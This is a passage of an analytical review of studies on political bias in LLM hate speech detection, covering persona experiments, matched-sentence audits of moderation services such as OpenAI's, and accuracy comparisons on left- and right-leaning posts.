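| Flagged as hateful (%) | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| IDEFICS-3 8B (memes) | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
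| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (memes) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (memes) | 48.6 | 48.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 |

Five of the six models flagged the most content with libertarian-left personas. The left-right axis doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5 32B flagged slightly less with authoritarian-left personas than with authoritarian-right ones, and Llama 70B flagged more with both libertarian groups than with both authoritarian ones. Libertarian personas may be stricter about speech because the PCT's social axis partly measures cultural progressivism, which could make a persona more sensitive to attacks on minorities.

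A persona can change how many posts a model flags while hardly changing its accuracy, as the published precision and recall show. These figures imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 posts were hateful, a smaller share than in the full dataset. Llama 70B missed 26% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones with authoritarian-right personas, compared with 17% and 24% with libertarian-left personas. With the libertarian-left personas, it therefore caught about 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones, which lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Lowering the threshold of an ordinary classifier would have a similar effect.

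Civelli and colleagues did not break these results down by target group or by the politics of the posts' authors. The flagging rates therefore show that a persona can make a model stricter overall, but not whether the extra flags fall mainly on right-wing authors or mainly protect left-wing groups.

The larger text models also separated the political groups more clearly. For Llama 70B, kappa was 0.878 within quadrants and 0.840 between them, compared with 0.836 and 0.826 for Llama 8B. IDEFICS-3 showed only a small gap (0.863 and 0.843), as it had in the earlier meme study. The larger effects come mainly from models that the earlier study did not test.

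The second study also used a more forceful prompt. The earlier prompt told the model to think carefully about how the described person would interpret the meme, while the new one required the entire analysis to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". This comes close to telling the model to change its strictness. If a model flags fewer posts when playing a conservative, it may just be following the instruction as it understands it.

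### Protecting the persona's own side

The clearest political effect came from posts that attack political groups. Civelli and colleagues took 688 of them from the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of Reddit posts. All 688 carry a hateful label. Each text model judged them with its 200 left-wing and 200 right-wing personas. The first number in each cell below is the percentage it flagged with left-wing personas, and the second is the percentage with right-wing ones:

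| Group under attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Communists | 65.0 / 43.0 | 51.1 / 39.0 | 68.8 / 55.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
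| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

The researchers summarise each comparison with an odds ratio. Llama 70B flagged attacks on liberals 69.6% of the time with left-wing personas, which gives odds of 69.6 to 30.4, or 2.29. With right-wing personas, the odds were 51.0 to 49.0, or 1.04. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2, so the odds of flagging were more than twice as high with a left-wing persona. For attacks on right-wingers, the odds ratio was 0.54, so the odds were lower with a left-wing persona.

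Both larger models showed this reversal for every group in the table. When given a left-wing or right-wing persona, they flagged more of the attacks on that persona's own side, a pattern the researchers call "defensive bias". A general change in strictness cannot explain it, because that would move all seven rows in the same direction.

Llama 8B did show this general change, flagging more with left-wing personas whoever was under attack. But the difference was somewhat larger for attacks on the left (about 18 percentage points on average) than for attacks on the right (about 13), so the small model may show a weak version of the same pattern. The contrast with Llama 70B, which comes from the same family, suggests that size matters, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Qwen2.5 32B is less informative here because it differs from the Llama models in more than size.

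The evidence about attacks on the right also comes from fewer posts. If the overall flagging rates pool all the posts, they imply that fewer than a third of the 688 posts attacked right-wing groups. Having hundreds of personas judge each post gives a precise estimate for those posts but does not enlarge the sample, so the odds ratio for, say, Republicans could change considerably with other posts. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because in two different models it was the same for all four left-wing groups and the opposite for all three right-wing groups.

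Every post in the experiment is labelled hateful, so the detection rate is the same as recall, and the experiment cannot measure false positives. Llama 70B's 75.9% detection rate for attacks on right-wingers could mean that right-wing personas make it better at recognising hate against that group, or that they make it flag almost any harsh remark about right-wingers. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to test it on harmless criticism of the same groups. According to the University of Queensland, Demartini described the models as judging "criticism directed at their ideological in-group more harshly", but the experiment included no posts labelled as legitimate criticism.

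A missed post may also not always be an error here, since most platform rules do not protect political affiliation. The prompt referred to "specific guidelines" but did not define hate speech, and it told the model to decide whether the persona would consider the text hateful. The low overall rates may partly reflect this ambiguity. The ambiguity cannot explain the reversal, though, because a consistent rule that excluded political groups would exclude both sides.

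The results also don't show whether the left-wing or the right-wing personas were more partisan. On average across the groups in the table, Llama 70B's right-wing personas flagged 68% of attacks on the right and 49% of attacks on the left, a gap of 19 points. Its left-wing personas flagged attacks on the left more often than attacks on the right, by about 9 points. But the attacks on the right may have been more blatant, which would widen the first gap and narrow the second. A run without a persona would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not report one for these posts.

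### Ten target groups, none of them political

Debevc and colleagues seem to have reached a different conclusion. They gave political personas to the eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models they had tested on the PCT. The personas had a very large effect on the models' PCT scores. Gemma 3 12B scored -2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, -7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics.

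Gemma 3 1B stayed near the centre of the map under every persona. Longer persona descriptions moved the larger models further from the centre but made no difference to those with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A study that finds no persona effect in a very small model may therefore show only that the model cannot follow the instruction.

The hate speech experiment used 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts from Hate-Identity for each of the ten target groups. Each model judged the posts under six conditions: no persona, a centrist persona and one from each of the four quadrants. For every condition, the researchers drew 300 combinations of instruction, introductory text, persona wording and target group, and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "hate".

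The persona's politics and its wording each moved the average probability by a standard deviation of at most 0.13, or about 13 percentage points in the most affected model. Debevc and colleagues call the effect modest, and it is small next to a shift of 14 points on a 20-point political axis. Still, it could change a detector's decision on many posts close to the threshold.

They contrast it with the differences between target groups, which they measured without personas. They used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). Averaged over the eight models, the AUC ranged from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

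The two figures are on different scales, so comparing them does not establish that target groups matter more than personas. If a persona adds 0.1 to the predicted probability that each post is hateful, the model will flag more posts at a fixed threshold, but the AUC will not change because hateful posts will outrank harmless ones as often as before. The comparison does show that these models were rather poor detectors for some groups, whatever persona they were given.

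The test also pooled all ten target groups, none of them political, when it measured the effect of personas. If a persona raises the probability by 10 points for half of the groups and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, the average stays the same even though the model now treats the groups very differently. The own-side pattern in Llama 70B is this kind of effect. The two studies are therefore compatible, because political personas can have a limited effect on the average hate score for identity groups and a much larger one on decisions about liberals or conservatives.

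A smaller experiment by Debevc and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked the models whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of its subject, such as voter photo ID. Left, right, authoritarian and libertarian personas each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, whereas a centrist persona lowered it by about 3. Thirty topics are too few to compare subjects reliably, but the drop suggests that personas interfere more when the material is politically disputed.

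### Uneven errors without a persona

The hate speech test also showed that models can be stricter about some groups than others when nobody assigns them any politics. From the precision and recall that Debevc and colleagues published, one can calculate both error rates for Gemma 3 27B without a persona:

| Target group | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 4% | 67% | 0.74 |
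| Christians | 40% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Black people | 20% | 63% | 0.64 |
| White people | 31% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Muslims | 31% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Women | 41% | 46% | 0.60 |

By AUC, the model separated hateful from harmless posts almost equally well whether they were about LGBTQ+ people or Christians. But it missed hate against Christians at ten times the rate and flagged far fewer of the harmless posts about them. It generally gave posts about Christians lower scores, so fewer of them reached the same threshold. Seven of the eight models differed in this direction. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, which performed close to chance.

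A left-leaning model might show this difference and the smaller one between Black and white people, but a simple political explanation does not fit the rest of the table. The model treated posts about Muslims and white people almost identically, and it missed more hate against women than against either group. The ten sets of posts also differ in more than their target. For example, harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people may contain more words that a model associates with abuse.

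Debevc and colleagues have not yet tested whether models with more left-leaning PCT scores show larger gaps between target groups, and leave that analysis to a later version of their paper. Because they use only eight models from two families, the analysis could provide only weak evidence of a connection.

### Why some models follow a persona more closely

Factors besides size also affect how strongly a model reacts to a persona. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) had eight models judge whether 297 tweets about the 2020 US election were offensive. The models played a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a progressive, in English, Polish and Russian. The persona's nationality changed with the language.

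DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reason before they answer, distinguished sharply between the personas. Correlations between far-right and progressive decisions ranged from -0.37 to 0.01, while those between moderate conservative and centrist decisions were at least 0.64. Language and nationality had little effect on either model's decisions. DeepSeek-V3, also a large model, answered without reasoning. Its far-right decisions in one language correlated with its progressive decisions almost as strongly as with its far-right decisions in other languages.

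These correlations make the personas' disagreements seem larger than they were. In one DeepSeek-R1 comparison, a progressive and a moderate conservative persona had a correlation of only 0.27 but gave the same answer for 54% of the tweets. The researchers also asked the reasoning models each question five times and removed the cases that split three to two, about 9% for the two large models, so the remaining decisions look more consistent than the models were.

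Some of the separation came directly from the prompt. In the profile of one moderate conservative, a 38-year-old American called Linda Carter, Pihulski and Kocoń wrote that she "might label overtly vulgar or conspiratorial tweets as offensive, even from the right". A model that follows this description is applying the researchers' rule rather than inferring her judgements from her politics. Such guidance suited their aim of tailoring decisions to different readers, but it makes the study weak evidence about political bias. They also did not use gold labels, so the study cannot show which persona made more errors.

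If reasoning does strengthen the effect of personas, most persona studies may understate it for current models, because they tested older ones. Safety training may weaken the effect. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared more heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones that have minimal safety training. Under a strict scoring rule, the aligned models reached 69.0% accuracy, against 64.1% for the uncensored models. Political personas also shifted the aligned models' decisions less.

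The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain. In the 2025 version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% accuracy for the aligned models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones, so the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 5 in the published version. They also called safety alignment a "strong ideological anchor" in the earlier version, but in the published one they attribute the differences to the models as companies and developers deploy them, not to safety training alone. Uncensored and aligned models may differ in other ways that affect their accuracy or their ability to play a role.

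A model that resists personas can still be biased. It might, for example, be stricter about attacks on liberals than about attacks on conservatives, whatever persona it is given. The finding mainly suggests that a proprietary chatbot with extensive safety training may not react to personas as strongly as the open models that Civelli and colleagues tested.

### What a persona can show about the default

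Moderation systems don't tell the model to adopt an extreme political persona, so these results apply to ordinary detectors only if a persona changes the model's decisions in the same way as the political leaning it already has. This may not be true, because a model might have learned that conservatives prefer a narrower definition of hate speech and apply it when the prompt describes a conservative, even if the political leaning in its own answers about taxes or immigration has no effect on how it classifies posts.

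A persona that changes a model's strictness may be accurately imitating a real difference between people. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in ten countries a hateful post and found that their ideology predicted how they wanted platforms to handle it. To test whether a persona does this accurately, researchers would have to compare its decisions with those of left-wing and right-wing labellers on the same posts, which Civelli and colleagues did not do.

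Outside hate speech, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models endorse messages that use persuasion techniques. Models given a neutral persona did not strongly endorse these messages, but their reactions became much more polarised when they were given partisan personas. The paper concludes that such answers should not be read as stable attitudes independent of the prompt.

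One way to see which persona the default most resembles is to compare how often each text model flagged Hate-Identity posts with and without a persona. Civelli and colleagues did not publish the rates without a persona, but they can be roughly estimated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and F1 depends on how those errors divide between missed hate and false alarms. If the models judged the same 10,000 posts, Llama 70B flagged about 36% of them by default, Llama 8B about 35% and Qwen about 32%.

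In all three cases, the default is closer to the libertarian-left personas than to the authoritarian-right ones. For Llama 70B, the libertarian-left personas flagged 36.7% of posts and the authoritarian-right ones 31.5%. A left-libertarian leaning that made the models stricter could explain this, but there are other explanations. Llama 8B flagged more posts by default than with any of the four groups of personas, so merely asking it to judge as someone else seems to have made it more lenient. Some personas with little political content, such as the sports fan, may also have ended up in the libertarian-left group because they barely changed the model's usual answers, which would also make their decisions resemble the default.

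The same comparison would be more revealing for the 688 political posts. With left-wing personas, Llama 70B flagged about 70% of the attacks on liberals and 63% of those on right-wingers, compared with 51% and 76% with right-wing personas. Running the model without a persona would show whether its own rates match either group's. This would add little computation, since the original experiment ran the model 400 times on each post.

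## Audits that swap the group named in a sentence

In a matched-sentence audit, researchers write a hostile sentence, put the names of different groups into it and compare the system's decisions. Unlike persona experiments, which change the instructions a model receives, these audits change only the post. Researchers need no access beyond the ability to submit text, so outsiders can audit a commercial service without its owner's help.

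### How the method works

The mild template "[Group] are selfish" produces matched sentences such as "Democrats are selfish" and "Republicans are selfish". Only the group's name differs, so if a detector treats the two sentences differently, the name must be the reason.

A difference in one pair could be a fluke, so researchers combine many templates with many insults. Suppose they submit 1,000 pairs, and the system flags both sentences in 300 pairs, neither in 550, only the one about Democrats in 100 and only the one about Republicans in 50. Its detection rates are then 40% for Democrats and 35% for Republicans. The evidence of unequal treatment is the 150 pairs with different decisions. The system favours Democrats in 100 of them by flagging only the insult about Democrats, and favours Republicans in the other 50.

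Swapping the group avoids a problem with collections such as Hate-Identity, where posts about one group may be more blatant than posts about another. It also works without gold labels. People may disagree about whether "Democrats are selfish" is hateful, but most would want the same answer for Republicans. Without labels, though, an audit cannot show whether the system is too strict about one group or too lenient about the other.

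The method measures target-side bias. This bias can also lead a detector to flag more authors on one side, but how many more depends on what people post, which templates cannot measure.

### Rozado's audit of OpenAI's moderation system

The best-known political audit of this kind, *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested OpenAI's moderation system as it stood in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the results that March.

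Rozado combined 19 sentence templates with 356 adjectives for negative traits and behaviour to make 6,764 sentences per group. His main chart covers 78 group names, so the audit used more than half a million sentences. He looked only at the system's score for hate. Other templates, and lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, gave similar results.

The system gave higher average scores to insults against liberals than to the same insults against conservatives, and to insults against Democrats than to those against Republicans. The report shows these averages as bars, without exact values for the four groups. It describes the bars both as the likelihood of a flag and as the average hate score. These differ because a higher score changes whether an insult is flagged only if it crosses the threshold.

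The statistics printed with the charts do limit how large the gaps can have been. Rozado used four party labels ("Democrats", "Democrat voters" and their Republican counterparts), and the choice of label explained 2.4% of the variance in scores. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the labels accounted for at most 0.006. With half the labels on each side, the average gap between the parties can be at most twice the square root of 0.006, or just under 0.16. The same calculation caps the gap at about 0.26 for the eight ideological labels and 0.28 for women and men. The party gap was therefore real but moderate at most, and scores varied much more among sentences about the same party than between the two parties.

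The chart of all 78 names puts them in order of their average score, with first place for the most protected group. Each left-wing label ranks above its right-wing counterpart:

| Left-wing label | Rank of 78 | Right-wing label | Rank of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
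| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

The ranking also depended on the name used for each group. "Right-wing people" ranked above "leftists", and "conservatives" ranked above "Democrats", so an auditor who compared only those names would have reported the opposite bias.

Disabled people, Black people, gay people and Asians were near the top of the full ranking. Muslims came 10th and Christians 37th, while women came 21st and men 51st. Wealthy people came last. Rozado concludes that the system mostly favoured groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but he notes that poor people, the elderly and people with little education received little protection. He also treats the political gap as an exception, because few people regard Democrats as disadvantaged.

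### Which objections explain the gap

A common reply is that hate speech policies rarely protect political groups; OpenAI, for example, now treats insults against them as harassment rather than hate speech. This explains why all 12 political labels were in the lower half of Rozado's ranking, but not why Republicans ranked below Democrats, since such policies leave out both parties.

The reply is still relevant to Rozado's result, because the gap in the hate score would overstate the overall difference in what the system flagged if it had put more of the insults against Republicans under harassment. An audit of today's system would need to check both categories. When OpenAI described the system in August 2022, the harassment category was not yet available, and the definition of hate referred to "specific chosen groups" without listing characteristics, so it is unclear how the company wanted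 the system to treat political groups at the time.

The templates are also artificial. Few people write "Republicans are" followed by one adjective from a list of 356, and real posts contain context, sarcasm and slang, which is a good reason not to use the size of the gap as an estimate for real posts. But artificiality alone cannot explain why the sentences about Democrats scored higher, because the sentences about Republicans were just as artificial.

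Associations learned from training data can explain a gap between two political groups. If hateful examples in the data mention liberals more often than conservatives, a classifier may treat the word "liberals" itself as a sign of hate. It would then give higher scores to insults against liberals than to the same insults against conservatives, without having any position on taxes or abortion.

Rozado's ranking contains signs of such associations. Insults against "people without a disability" ranked 24th, above the same insults against Native Americans or Christians. A reaction to the word "disability" would explain this better than a preference for disadvantaged groups, which would not extend to people without a disability. Similarly, "Blacks" ranked 2nd but "African Americans" 19th.

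Associations with single words explain the results for political labels less convincingly, because all six pairs differ in the same direction. However, the labels are related, so training data with more hate against the left in general could affect all of them. A political leaning in the underlying model could also produce the pattern. The audit cannot distinguish between these causes. In the same report, Rozado found that ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers on 14 of 15 political tests, but ChatGPT and the moderation classifier were separate models.

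Learned associations would not excuse the gap. They only weaken the claim that the system protects one party more because it leans left.

### How OpenAI used the same kind of template

OpenAI had found unwanted associations in its classifier before Rozado tested it. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how the company built the classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. An earlier version labelled the two words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The classifier could also mistake the phrase "all immigrants" for hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful.

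To correct this, the developers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". They labelled the sentence hateful when the subject was a demographic term such as "Latino" and safe when it was an object such as "black blanket". They wanted the classifier to learn that a group's name combined with a negative word may be hateful, but that neither is enough by itself.

Adding 69,000 such synthetic examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures, across all thresholds, how well a classifier finds hateful posts without flagging harmless ones (1 is perfect). Adding another 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. These figures measure overall quality, and the paper gives no comparable figure for bias. It reports that the templates reduced the problem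 "to some degree", but that words such as "gay" could still raise the hate score.

Because the training contrasts groups with objects, it can teach a classifier that insulting Latinos is worse than insulting a blanket, but it does not directly teach the classifier to treat two groups alike. If the developers left some groups out of the templates, the training could even widen the gap between those groups and the ones they included. Rozado's sentences closely resemble these templates, so part of his ranking may reflect which groups OpenAI had included. This could be another cause of the political gap, but only if OpenAI's examples covered Democrats and Republicans unequally.

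Other developers have since used matched sentences to address this weakness. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) describes two datasets in which every identity group appears in the same contexts. Safety classifiers adjusted using these datasets treated groups more equally, with little effect on performance.

OpenAI has replaced the model that Rozado audited. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which describes the current model, repeats the account of the templates and warns that the model may still treat some demographic groups differently. The document reports accuracy for each category of harmful content but does not compare political groups, so outside auditors would have to test whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans still exists.

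### Seven systems and 125 groups

The closest thing to a retest is a much larger audit, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025). It compared the newer OpenAI model with Mistral's moderation service, Google's Perspective API (an older tool that scores how toxic a comment is) and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Most also end with an incitement, ranging from a call to protest to a call for extermination. Combining these parts gave 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. The rest of the 1.3 million sentences were positive or neutral.

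On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2. Part of this disagreement comes from the scales, because the moderation services return a confidence score that a text is hateful, Perspective returns a toxicity score, and the general models rated each text from 1 to 10. The same score may therefore mean different things for different systems.

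The thresholds for flagging text also differ. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text above a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's above about 0.63. The general models had no fixed threshold. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians or "woke people" at a lower score (about 0.4) than sentences about Asians (about 0.5). A comparison of scores alone, which may be what Rozado's charts show, would miss this unequal treatment.

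The disagreement was mainly between models, and the wording of the prompt mattered little. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each general-purpose model gave very similar answers to all ten. These classifications were much more stable than the answers Röttger and colleagues got from older models on the Political Compass Test.

Seventeen of the groups were ideological. The full list of names includes Democrats, Republicans, liberals, conservatives and Marxists, as well as insulting terms such as "libtards" and "RINOs". Hateful sentences about ideological groups scored 0.557 on average, compared with 0.786 for race and 0.822 for sexual orientation. This fits the usual policies, even though the researchers deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech. But the ideological average combines left-wing and right-wing groups, so it cannot show a bias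 toward either.

Fasching and Lelkes do not discuss how the scores for Democrats compare with those for Republicans, or those for liberals with those for conservatives. Their most detailed political example is "woke people", which can be set beside their figures for Christians:

| Average score for hateful sentences | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
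| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

All six systems gave higher scores to attacks on Christians, and the difference was by far the largest for OpenAI's service. A system that simply favoured the left would be unlikely to produce this result. OpenAI's written policy, which protects religion but not ideology, explains it better. But there are Christians on both sides of politics, so this comparison cannot replace one between the two parties.

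The group named can change a score greatly even when the sentence is positive. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to friendly statements about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. For statements such as "All alt-right members are great people", Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o 0.000. Praising an extremist group may itself be objectionable, so a high score is not necessarily a mistake. But Mistral's service also averaged above 0.1 for positive statements about Republicans, white-collar workers and blind people. The score for Republicans is not clear evidence of political bias, because the other two groups are not political and the researchers give no figure for Democrats.

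The audit covers only English, and its sentences are as artificial as Rozado's. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' decisions with people's judgements of hate speech. Where the systems disagree, this would help show which is closest to what readers consider hateful.

### False alarms about harmless text

A system that protects every group equally from insults may still wrongly flag harmless posts about some of them. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured such errors in five systems: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, Llama Guard (a version of Llama trained for moderation) and Claude with a moderation prompt. They tested the systems on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000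 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. Their nine identity groups cover gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability, but not politics.

For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, their measure is a ratio:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 1 means the system wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts in general. Among the longer texts, Claude wrongly flagged about 8% overall but 25% of those about men, which gives a value of about 3.

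Most groups, dominant as well as marginalised, had values above 1 in most systems. The main exceptions were texts about Christians and straight people. On the short texts, Claude (1.97) and Llama Guard (2.33) had their highest values for white people, and OpenAI's service (2.19) had its highest for people of non-Christian religions. A left-leaning system that favoured speech about minorities would probably not produce this mixture, though the measure covers only false alarms, not missed hate.

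The study also found that success on templates does not always carry over to other text. On a dataset of short matched phrases that differ only in the identity term, OpenAI's service had a value of 0 for six of the nine groups and 0.1 for non-Christian religions, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar templates. But the value was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, so the training had not removed the association with words for sexual orientation. Yet across all the short texts, the same service wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions at more than twice the overall rate.

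A system can therefore pass a matched-sentence test for a group and still make uneven errors about that group in ordinary posts. A system may also fail the test without making uneven errors in ordinary posts. If an auditor found today that OpenAI's service treats "Democrats are selfish" and "Republicans are selfish" identically, this would be weak evidence that it treats real posts about the two parties equally.

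Politics was nonetheless common in the false alarms. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 short texts that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged and found that 42 mentioned political figures, systems or ideologies. The count was 35 for Claude and 26 for Llama Guard. Among harmless texts that received high scores, it was 25 for Google and 6 for Perspective. Many of the texts were argumentative.

These counts don't show that the systems are especially prone to flagging political speech, because the researchers did not report how many of the correctly passed texts were political. If 80% of all harmless texts in the collection mentioned politics, 42 out of 50 would be unremarkable. The labels may also explain some of the errors, since Claude wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless short texts, which suggests that its prompt set a stricter standard than the labellers used. The researchers also did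 not sort the political texts by side, so the false alarms could have fallen mainly on the left, mainly on the right or equally on both.

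## Real political posts and the human labels they are scored against

Matched sentences isolate a detector's reaction to the name of a group, but real posts by left-wing and right-wing users differ in more than one word. To learn whether a detector makes more mistakes on one side's posts, researchers have to run it on real posts, sort them by politics and compare its decisions with human labels. Very few have done this for hate speech. The results also depend on which posts researchers collect and who labels them, and either choice can produce a gap between the two sides' error rates that has nothing to do with the model.

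### ChatGPT on gun control and abortion

The closest thing to a direct test is a student project, *Understanding how ChatGPT’s political bias impacts hate speech and offensive language detection* (Clews, 2024). Clews had ChatGPT look for hate speech and offensive language in X posts about gun control and abortion rights. ChatGPT was right about 68% of the left-leaning posts and 59% of the right-leaning ones. Clews describes this as a minor left-leaning bias, clearest on abortion.

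The study covers only two issues and one model, a version of ChatGPT that is now old. It appeared in *The Young Researcher*, a journal for student research. A nine-point gap could also easily occur by chance. With 100 posts on each side, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and it would take roughly 220 posts per side to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether ChatGPT was too harsh on right-leaning posts or too lenient. It could have treated both sides alike. Suppose it missed half of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless ones, regardless of their political leaning. If 28% of the left-leaning posts and 64% of the right-leaning ones were hateful, its accuracy would be 68% and 59%, exactly as reported. A difference that large is unlikely in a random sample, but a smaller one could still explain part of the gap.

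### Accuracy on left-leaning and right-leaning texts

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, did a larger study of a related task, stance classification, in which a model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a target such as Hillary Clinton or legal abortion. They tested seven open models and GPT-3.5 with four prompts each, on 2,606 right-leaning and 1,499 left-leaning texts from three existing datasets.

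They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Averaging their published scores over all models and prompts gives:

| Dataset | Left-leaning texts | Right-leaning texts |
|---|---|---|
| BASIL (news articles) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| SemEval2016 (tweets on abortion, feminism, climate and other topics) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Elections2016 (tweets on Clinton and Trump) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

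For each set of tweets, the paper's text gives the opposite side as favoured, so one of the two versions must be mislabelled. In either version, the favoured side changes from one set to the other, whereas a model that simply understood left-wing opinions better would do better on them in both.

The way the researchers assigned political sides may explain part of this. In SemEval2016, every left-leaning tweet supports its target and every right-leaning tweet opposes it. A model that recognises support more easily than opposition would therefore look politically biased, even if it had no political leaning. In Elections2016, each side contains both support for one candidate and opposition to the other.

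Ng and colleagues found no significant differences between the models and conclude that the gaps come mainly from the data, possibly including the biases of the people who labelled it. They have strong evidence that the dataset matters but weaker evidence that the model doesn't, because they pooled the three datasets when comparing models, and gaps in opposite directions could cancel out. In the published scores, GPT-3.5 usually did better on the right-leaning tweets in SemEval2016 and the left-leaning ones in Elections2016, while most other models did the reverse.

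One of the four prompts told the models to explain a text's political bias before judging its stance, but this did not reduce the gap between the two sides.

### Newer models and political posts

More recent studies mostly measure tasks close to hate speech detection. *Polarization by Default* (2026) tested how models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose which posts to recommend. Right-leaning authors were the largest group in the pool, at 43.4%, but left-leaning authors' share of the recommendations was about 9 percentage points higher than their share of the pool.

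Since all three companies' models did this, the paper suggests that they learned similar associations from their training data. The models could also have been reacting to something in the posts, such as insults or unsupported claims, that was more common on one side. Either explanation could account for the difference in shares. A model may also decline to recommend a post without judging it hateful.

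A model may also react to an author's party when it knows the party. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Vallejo Vera and Driggers that party cues affect how LLMs label political text. This fits Chen and colleagues' results for motions attributed to different parties. A hashtag or slogan in a post can reveal the author's political side even without the author's name.

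Political topics themselves seem to make LLMs more likely to flag harmless text as toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined which topics LLMs associate with toxicity when they make this mistake. Political themes had the strongest association with these false positives, and GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes than less advanced models. These findings alone do not show that one political side is affected more than the other.

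### Why unequal flag rates prove nothing by themselves

Outsiders can usually see, at best, how many posts or accounts a platform acts against, not the errors it makes. Complaints about political bias often start from those counts.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for everyone. In group A, 10% of posts are hateful, and in group B, 20% are:

| Per 1,000 posts | Group A | Group B |
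|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 40 |
| All posts flagged | 125 (12.5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 36% | 20% |

The detector would appear biased against group B to someone comparing flag rates, but against group A to someone comparing the share of flags that are mistaken. Both figures depend on how much hate each group posts, whereas recall and the false positive rate do not.

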